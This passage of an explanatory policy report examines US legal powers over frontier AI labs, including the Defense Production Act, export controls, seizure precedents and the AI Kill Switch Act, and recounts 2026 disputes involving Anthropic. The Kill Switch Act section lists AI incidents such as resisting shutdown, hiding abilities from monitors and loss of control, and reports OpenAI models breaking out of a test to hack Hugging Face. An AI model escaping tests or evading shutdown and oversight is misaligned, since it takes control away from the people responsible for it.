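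Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and might be able to use it to claim most of a lab's computers for military work. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used the power since, so it is hard to know how broadly courts would let them apply it. For some uses of Title I, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might well qualify.

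Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government can fund companies to expand production needed for national defence. For example, a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York is due to get $42 million, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). An AI company short of electricity might accept such money and its conditions, but it could also refuse.

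Title VII lets officials demand information. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that Trump later rescinded. This power may be the most useful part of the Act against a company with a secret lead, since it could cover models the company has never released. Title VII also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements between companies, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. A president who wanted the leading labs to pause together could try to use this provision, if he could present the pause as a contribution to national defence.

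### Supplying a model and retraining it

Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, just after the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argued that the legality of using the DPA depended on which of two demands the government made.

The government might demand the existing Claude model without the limits in Anthropic's contract. Officials would say they wanted an existing product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would say the limits are part of its service, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because a supplier can normally refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.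 Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government, although neither side was certain to win.

Alternatively, the government might order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions built into the model. The legal case for this is weaker because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe that the DPA lets them order products a company does not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court had just struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

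The closest precedent for ordering a company to retrain its model is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. But retraining also raises a free speech question that the courts have not settled. If training a model resembles editing a newspaper, an order to remove the model's restrictions might force the company to express values it rejects.

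The government would probably demand that a company attempting a private exit hand over a model it had never released. The government's case would be stronger because the model already existed, but weaker because the company was not supplying it to anyone. Title I of the Defense Production Act would be a poor basis for an order simply to stop research, because Congress wrote it to get things made. Officials would do better to order enough military work to occupy the company's computers.

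The DPA carries criminal penalties, so a company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Often the government would not need to issue one. Baker points out that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power they might use.

### A law close to expiry

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but it let the Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

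Congress extended the Act before its next deadline, 30 September 2026, through a stopgap spending bill. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the laws that the final bill extended. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

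Congress had still not passed another stopgap by 30 November (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March. If Congress misses the deadline, or leaves the DPA out of the next stopgap, the government will lose its Title I powers until Congress restores them.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government could still turn to older laws. President George H. W. Bush used such laws to keep defence orders moving when the Act lapsed before the 1991 Gulf War, and two of them allow seizure. One lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The other applies only during a war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both for factories and physical goods, so they are an awkward fit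 for a general-purpose AI model in a data centre.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes H.R. 7688, a bill that would extend the DPA to September 2031 and let the president use Title I only in a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new limit might not protect an AI company much, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency.

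### Export controls on a single company

The government used a different law in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

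The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even within the United States, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

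An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the order fits export law. Export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology, but a chatbot's user receives answers, not the model. The Commerce Department could have argued that some answers contain controlled technology, but its letter named the models. The department may have been targeting answers that users could get in future, although it has said that potential access is not a release. In principle, it could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items.

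A company would find it hard to make these arguments in court. The 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, though a company can still argue that an order goes beyond the statute or violates the Constitution.

Export controls would also leave a large gap if a company were attempting a private exit. If only Americans used its best model, and only inside the United States, the company would not be exporting anything. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose. The company would have to keep foreign researchers who are not permanent residents away from the model, which could be a serious loss, but the rest of its staff could keep using it.

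### Emergencies, purchasing and secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut an AI company off from foreign investors, customers and suppliers, but not to take ownership of an American company. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions that President Trump had imposed under the law on the video app TikTok, partly because the law exempts information. An AI company might argue that this exemption also covers model weights.

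A much older power, in the Communications Act, comes closer to a takeover. A president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. Congress had telephone and telegraph networks in mind. Government lawyers might argue that the power covers the cables connecting data centres, but extending it to the models inside would be much harder.

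Other statutes let officials exclude a supplier from government purchasing if they consider it a supply-chain risk. This can also stop defence contractors from using the supplier's products in some of their government work. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. Rozenshtein found that hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel Anthropic to supply it. Exclusion can cost a company a great deal of money, but it gives officials no control over research, and a company already planning to stop selling its best model would have less to lose.

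The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if an agency decides that publication would endanger national security. But this works through patent applications, so a company can avoid it by never applying, and frontier labs already keep many of their most valuable methods as trade secrets. A secrecy order would also do little to constrain a company that wanted to keep its methods to itself, although it might stop the company from sharing safety research with competitors.

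### The steel mills

If a president took over a lab without first establishing a legal basis, the courts could rule against the takeover. Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three, and Truman returned the mills.

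Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman had authority from neither. Title II of the DPA was still in force, but the government had not used it and told the Court that its procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

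Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

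Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. A priority order under the DPA would belong in the first, as long as the president stayed within the Act. A seizure of an AI lab would be harder to place. The company would argue that Congress deliberately ended the power to requisition property in 1953, so a seizure would defy the will of Congress. The government would answer that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use, and that Congress did not have superintelligence in mind in 1953. The company seems to have the better case, since the Court refused to let Truman seize the mills without Congress's approval even during a war.

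This protects a company from the president but not from Congress, which could pass a new seizure law within days if the company alarmed both parties enough. The company could then lose its best legal argument. Congress authorized military force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The cost of a seizure

Even if a law authorized a takeover, the government would have to pay for it, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property taken for public use. Courts usually set this at the market price, which for OpenAI could be hundreds of billions of dollars. Copying a company's weights could be expensive too, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

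The duty to pay compensation is unlikely to stop a determined government, because it can pay after the seizure. If Congress has authorized the seizure, the owners normally cannot block it merely because they have not yet been paid. They can sue for payment while officials run the company. A court would then have to value a company that might have been months away from dominating the world economy. Courts usually compensate owners for what they lost, not for what the government gained, but here both amounts would be largely guesswork.

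The government usually owes no compensation for an order that only restricts a company. Courts sometimes treat a restriction as a taking if it destroys almost all of a property's value, but a company that can still sell its older models would struggle to prove such a loss.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a government power to shut down AI models directly. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would cover a system if its developer had used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, offered the system to others, and earned at least $500 million a year from it.

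These companies would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut their models down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a shutdown or a milder measure once a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
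- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or about $1.8 billion over a three-month lead. That is roughly 0.2% of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. The penalty would do little to deter a company that expected to win a decisive strategic advantage, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

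The bill is poorly suited to preventing a private exit. It covers systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover a model that the company kept to itself unless the Department of Homeland Security used its power to update the definition by rule. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that it would therefore probably not have applied when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, one of the episodes that its sponsors cited. Most importantly, the incidents it covers all involve an AI system that malfunctions or disobeys, so a system that faithfully helped its company gain power over everyone else might never trigger the law.

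The bill went to a committee, and it will die with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Stopping a company and running it

Nearly all these laws let officials prohibit activities, while Title I of the Defense Production Act is the main one that lets them require work. If a lab's researchers resign rather than do that work, the government has no obvious way to keep them, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude and none of these laws authorizes conscripting civilians.

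Delay can favour the government even when it loses in court. A trial judge ruled against Truman three weeks after he seized the steel mills, but higher courts let the government keep them while it appealed. The Supreme Court also ruled against him, 55 days after the seizure. That was very fast for such an important case, but a company with a two-month lead would have lost almost all of it by then.

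Delay could also help the company. If a judge suspended an order early on, the company could keep working for weeks while both sides prepared their arguments, and a later ruling for the government might come too late. Judges can act within days, but they tend to defer to the president on national security, and they would have few ways to check what either side told them about an unreleased model. The Kill Switch Act would favour the government here. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could also go to a federal appeals court. The request to the secretary would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days.

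## How states have treated private firms that held strategic technologies

Between 1917 and 2000, the US government dealt with at least six technologies that mattered greatly to national security and that private firms held or wanted. It made only atomic energy a lasting state monopoly, and it had paid for the atomic bomb itself. In several of the other cases, it got what it most wanted from the firms without taking their property. Aschenbrenner thinks it insane to expect the government to leave superintelligence to a startup. His view rests on the more general claim that states never leave such important technologies in private hands, which American history does not support.

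### The atomic monopoly

In the Manhattan Project, the usual precedent for a government takeover of AI, the government hired companies to help build the atomic bomb rather than taking it from a private owner. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. The companies contributed their knowledge of chemistry and engineering, and the government owned the plants, the material and the bombs.

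After the war Congress tried to make this monopoly permanent. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. In January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the entire atomic program, including thousands of soldiers, officials and contractors' employees. According to the Nuclear Museum, one commissioner said Congress had never given a peacetime agency such broad authority.

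The monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. Critics complained that the law shut out private enterprise, overemphasized military uses and created needless secrecy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. In August 1954 a new act let the commission license companies to use nuclear materials and to build and run power plants, according to the DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). Companies could not own their nuclear fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

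The contractors kept their fees and expertise, and gained a civilian business about a decade later. They never had a bomb they could have withheld from the government, so their case is a poor test of how a government responds when a company develops a strategic technology first.

### The railways, borrowed for a war

The American railways are a better example of a seizure. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, private companies owned the railways that carried troops, coal and munitions to the ports. The companies tried to coordinate traffic voluntarily, but by winter loaded wagons had jammed the lines to the east coast. President Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December, under a power Congress had given him the year before.

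The US government ran the railways for 26 months and returned them in March 1920, more than a year after the fighting in the First World War stopped. Shareholders kept their property and received rent based on recent profits. The railway unions wanted public ownership, but Congress refused.

This precedent might reassure an AI company's investors. It is much less reassuring for anyone planning a private exit, because 26 months is longer than the lead Greenblatt expects a company to have on its own. The owners could get their company back, but too late to use its lead.

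The historian Thomas Hanna lists many other American nationalizations in a summary republished by the history website Bunk. The government nationalized the telephone network and the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, among others, during the First World War, and hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. Most of Hanna's later peacetime examples are firms in financial trouble, such as the bankrupt railways of the 1970s, the savings and loan industry in the 1980s, and the banks and carmakers of the 2000s. Exceptions include a Tennessee electricity company nationalized during the New Deal. But the United States has rarely taken over a thriving company in peacetime, and a company near a decisive strategic advantage would presumably be thriving.

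### Radio and satellites

In 1919 the US Navy stopped General Electric from selling a strategic technology, and did so without buying the company or issuing an order. General Electric made the Alexanderson alternator, then the best transmitter for sending radio messages across oceans. British Marconi, which already dominated international radio, wanted exclusive use of the alternator. Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters and later added $1 million towards development costs, according to a naval history on earlyradiohistory.us.

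The offer alarmed the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, who was campaigning unsuccessfully for the government to own radio outright. Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York on 7 April. According to an early account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, Owen Young of General Electric questioned them at length and came to think going ahead with the British would be unpatriotic.

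General Electric also had a commercial reason to listen. Its only other customer for the alternators was the US government, according to the trade magazine TWICE, and it needed to recover their development costs. The officers suggested that it form an American company strong enough to compete with Marconi as an equal. By October, General Electric had set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American subsidiary.

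General Electric gave up one sale and gained the leading position in American radio. The Navy gained influence over the new company, RCA, and several officers sat on its board, according to Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum. The subsidiary lost out. The Navy had taken over its operations during the war because, IEEE's *RCA Radio Central* explains, the subsidiary could not show that it was free of British control. The government later opposed the monopoly it had encouraged. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric agreed to give up its stake in RCA.

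Congress treated satellites in a similar way. In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T launched Telstar, which relayed live television across the Atlantic. AT&T had paid for the satellite and wanted to build a commercial system, but it needed the government's rockets to reach orbit. Less than two months later, over the objections of a group of senators who wanted public ownership, a new law gave the American share of international satellite communications to a separate private corporation, Comsat. Telephone companies could buy half the shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of the 15 directors. AT&T kept its technology and became the largest shareholder, but it did not control the business it had hoped to build.

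Officials in both cases could have demanded much more, but they settled for control over who would run the country's international links, the issue that worried them.

### Encryption

The US government did much worse with encryption. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), describes how it spent more than 20 years trying to restrict strong cryptography and then largely gave up. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency had a near monopoly on the field. Then university researchers began publishing their own methods, and companies built products from them. The agency pressed researchers to withdraw papers and used the Invention Secrecy Act against patents, but it relied mainly on export controls, which let companies sell strong encryption at home but generally only a weaker kind abroad.

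In 1991 a freelance programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released a free program for encrypting email. Volunteers in several cities, including Amsterdam and Auckland, helped improve it. Federal investigators spent three years deciding whether Zimmermann had broken export law, and dropped the case in 1996.

In April 1993 President Clinton announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let officials decrypt them with a court's permission. In return, companies that used it would face looser export rules. All but two of the 320 public comments on the plan were negative, and even the Department of Energy objected. Companies sold fewer than 8,000 devices beyond the 9,000 that the Justice Department had agreed to buy. A revised scheme in 1996 also failed, and in January 2000 the White House lifted most of the remaining limits on encryption exports.

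The companies kept their products and customers and did not have to give the government their encryption keys. They won partly because foreign firms already sold similar products, so the export controls hurt American companies' sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it.

The export controls still had some effect. Many companies made only the weaker export version of their products, which left Americans with weaker encryption too, and the FBI conceded that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption. Delaying it by a few years did not save the policy in the 1990s, but even a few months' delay could ruin a private exit. The National Security Agency also found companies willing to help it quietly. Leung cites a Reuters report that the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products.

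### How the relationship changes as a technology matures

Leung finds that relations between the US government and private firms changed in much the same way in cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology. The government paid for much of the early research, when the returns were too uncertain for investors. Once products looked profitable, companies took over most of the funding and innovation, and the government increasingly became a customer. Later a few companies came to dominate, and officials grew more worried about where the technology was going and used the law to restrict it.

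The restrictions on satellites came from fear of China's rise. Those on biotechnology came from fear of terrorism, especially after the anthrax letters of 2001, which led to tighter rules on dangerous research and on which foreigners could do it. With encryption, officials feared hackers and the loss of their own ability to eavesdrop.

Leung found that officials became more dependent on companies and more willing to restrict them at the same time, which bears on the idea that a company could stay in charge because the government needs it. The Pentagon leased commercial satellites while Congress tightened the rules on exporting them. The government relied on biotechnology companies to help defend the country against germ attacks while regulating the field more strictly. Dependence helped companies stay private, since nobody nationalized either industry, but it did not leave them free to sell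 to whomever they liked.

Leung also found three main reasons why some cases fit the pattern better than others. In technologies that began as military projects, officials cared about security from the start, whereas in biotechnology they cared about economic growth first. The government had the most power over aerospace companies, which could hardly survive without its contracts. Some companies also had much more to fear from public criticism than others. Apple and Google, which sell to consumers, publicly refused to hand user data to the National Security Agency, while less visible service providers cooperated.

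She applied the pattern to AI in 2019, when many people thought the big technology companies were too powerful to regulate. She predicted that the government would increasingly restrict them, particularly through export controls, and that AI researchers would lose influence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic confirmed the first prediction. The second also looks fairly accurate so far. More than 1,200 AI workers asked the government in July to plan for a slowdown, but two months later Trump promised never to stifle the technology.

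### What seems to predict the outcome

The table compares the cases on five things that might explain how much control the government gained. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | War | Physical bottleneck | Who paid for development | Ease of copying | Civilian market at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | World war | Tracks and trains | Investors | Very hard | Very large | Temporary seizure |
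| Radio, 1919 | Just over | Transmitters | General Electric | Hard | Growing | Private company backed by the Navy |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Just over | Uranium and reactors | Government | Hard | None | State monopoly |
| Satellites, 1962 | Cold War | Rockets | Both | Hard | Promising | Private company with some public directors |
| Encryption, 1990s | No | None | Both | Very easy | Growing fast | Controls mostly abandoned |
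| Biotechnology, from 1980 | No | Few | Government, then companies | Moderate | Large | Regulation and contracts |
| AI, late 2026 | No, but rivalry with China | Chips, data centres and power | Mostly companies | Methods easy, guarded weights harder | Very large | Not yet settled |

War seems to matter most in whether a state takes over a company. The United States is not at war with China, so AI is closer to satellites than to railways, and the best guess is that the government would control AI companies without owning them. But a company near a decisive strategic advantage might change that even without a war, because officials who believed that the balance of world power would shift within months might well act as if a war had begun.

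Whether control works depends more on physical bottlenecks. Soldiers can guard a railway or a reactor, and a government that owns the rockets can decide who reaches orbit, but people could carry Zimmermann's encryption program anywhere on a disk. Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption was because it needs many advanced chips. The government does not own most of these chips, but it can find the buildings that hold them.

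Who paid for the research is less useful for predicting whether the government will get its way. Private investors built the railways, and General Electric paid to develop the alternator, but the government still got its way in both cases. Private funding seems to make compensation more likely, and permanent state ownership less likely, after the government intervenes. AI's funding is very unlike the atomic bomb's. Leung notes that Amazon and Alphabet each spent more than $13 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US government budgeted about $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in 2019.

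How easily AI can be copied depends on how much its developer releases. Leung expected export controls to work poorly on AI software, as they had on encryption. That is probably right for published methods and for models whose weights anyone can download. But a company that protects its lead by keeping its weights secret on its own servers can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after a single letter. This gives officials one place to apply pressure.

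A large civilian market helped the encryption companies by giving them allies. Banks, software firms and ordinary users wanted encryption and told Congress so. Similarly, the hope of civilian nuclear power helped to end the state's monopoly on reactors. Leading AI companies have far more customers than the encryption companies had, which should make a full government takeover harder.

But a company attempting a private exit would lose much of this protection. If it kept its best model to itself, no customers would depend on that model or complain when officials restricted it. It also could not argue, as the encryption companies did, that buyers would get the same thing abroad, because a decisive lead means nobody abroad has it. As a company neared a decisive strategic advantage, its situation would become less like the encryption dispute, the one case that the government clearly lost.

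### Too few cases, and none close enough

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five possible causes. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the cases cover at most six. The railway case, for instance, involved both a world war and a severe bottleneck, so nobody can tell from that case alone which mattered more. Anyone choosing examples after the fact can also find a factor that seems to explain each result.

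Leung's choice of cases may understate how much control states take. She left out nuclear technology because it had too few general uses to be a good match for AI. That is reasonable, since AI is useful almost everywhere, but it removes the case in which the government took the most control. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be mainly a weapon should give that case more weight. Her examples are also all American, and a state with weaker courts or less respect for private property might have seized more.

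The most serious problem with these precedents is that none of the companies could have threatened the government. General Electric could embarrass the Navy by selling transmitters to the British, but it had no means of disarming the Navy. Of the technologies discussed here, only the atomic bomb might have given its holder a decisive advantage, and no company ever controlled one.

The East India Company is perhaps the closest a private firm has come to having the power of a state, although its power came from trade and conquest more than technology. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 men. The British government gained control of it gradually. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, set up a board to direct its policy in 1784, and later ended its trading monopolies. In 1858, after a rebellion in India, the Crown took over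 its territory and troops. Parliament could take 85 years because the company's armies were months away by sea and never threatened London.

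## What the US government did to the leading AI companies in 2026

The Trump administration clashed with Anthropic twice in 2026, for almost opposite reasons. In February the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, more freely than the company would allow. In June the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to let far fewer people use its newest models. The first dispute was still in court in late November. The second lasted 18 days, but it changed how leading American labs release their models.

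### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had loosened its terms for the armed forces, but its contracts with them still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would remove both limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling.

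American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that month. According to press reports that Anthropic later gave the court, the company raised concerns with the military contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

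On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. The Pentagon threatened that if he refused, it would end the contract, use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, and label it a supply-chain risk, a status officials normally reserve for foreign companies such as Huawei. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

OpenAI soon signed its own contract for classified systems. It announced limits on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits were close to what Anthropic had wanted. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points out that OpenAI could enforce its limits only by walking away from the contract.

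On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk rather than using the Defense Production Act. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump banned the company from the whole federal government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

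Anthropic kept control of its two limits because nobody forced it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it lost much of its government business as a result. Hegseth could break with Anthropic because other labs were ready to sell to the Pentagon.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Narrower law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Broader law (the 2018 supply-chain security act) |
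|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | 26 March: grants Anthropic an injunction | 8 April: refuses to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label is unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them. Invoking national security, she wrote, "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she also noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after labelling it, which she thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

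The judges in Washington applied a broader definition. Two of the three held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and that the supplier's motives are irrelevant. Anthropic had told them it had no back door or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. He also rejected the claim of retaliation, because in his view Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

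Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to all of them. It might even apply to a lab that trained its models to refuse to help with a coup, which is a safeguard against a seizure of power. But the label gives officials no control over what a company builds.

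On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably take this case too. By then, more than eight months had passed since Hegseth applied the label, almost as long as the longest lead Greenblatt gives a company acting alone.

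### The June memorandum

While the lawsuits continued, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June to stop other suppliers from putting the military in this position. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If officials apply this strictly, OpenAI could find it hard to enforce its limits by withdrawing.

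The memorandum also tells agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

This weakens the idea that a company could stay in charge because the armed forces need it. Officials foresaw this dependence and acted against it early. Even so, Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos, the company's best model for hacking, against foreign adversaries. Part of the government was therefore relying on a company the Pentagon had called a danger.

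### From Mythos to a voluntary review

Until the spring of 2026, the administration mostly wanted fewer rules for AI companies. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, this ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' attempts to break their own models' safeguards.

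In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos. The company thought it too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to selected companies and agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. The White House then became involved in deciding who else should have it. By early May, the government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

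On 2 June, 12 days after calling off the first signing, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites companies to submit their most capable models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Trump included a clause stating that the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, his administration used export law to take two models off the market.

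### Eighteen days in June

Officials had told Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking, and gave the more dangerous Mythos 5 to a limited group. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

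Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering officials' request for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026). By the morning of Friday 12 June the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director were discussing what to do.

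The two sides disagree about the rest of that day. According to We Got This Covered, a news site that retold Politico's report, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" and said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People close to the company deny that there was a retreat. They say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that in the first call officials only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details. They also deny that Anthropic ever refused to fix a problem.

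In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, the company did not do so immediately, and an order followed the same day.

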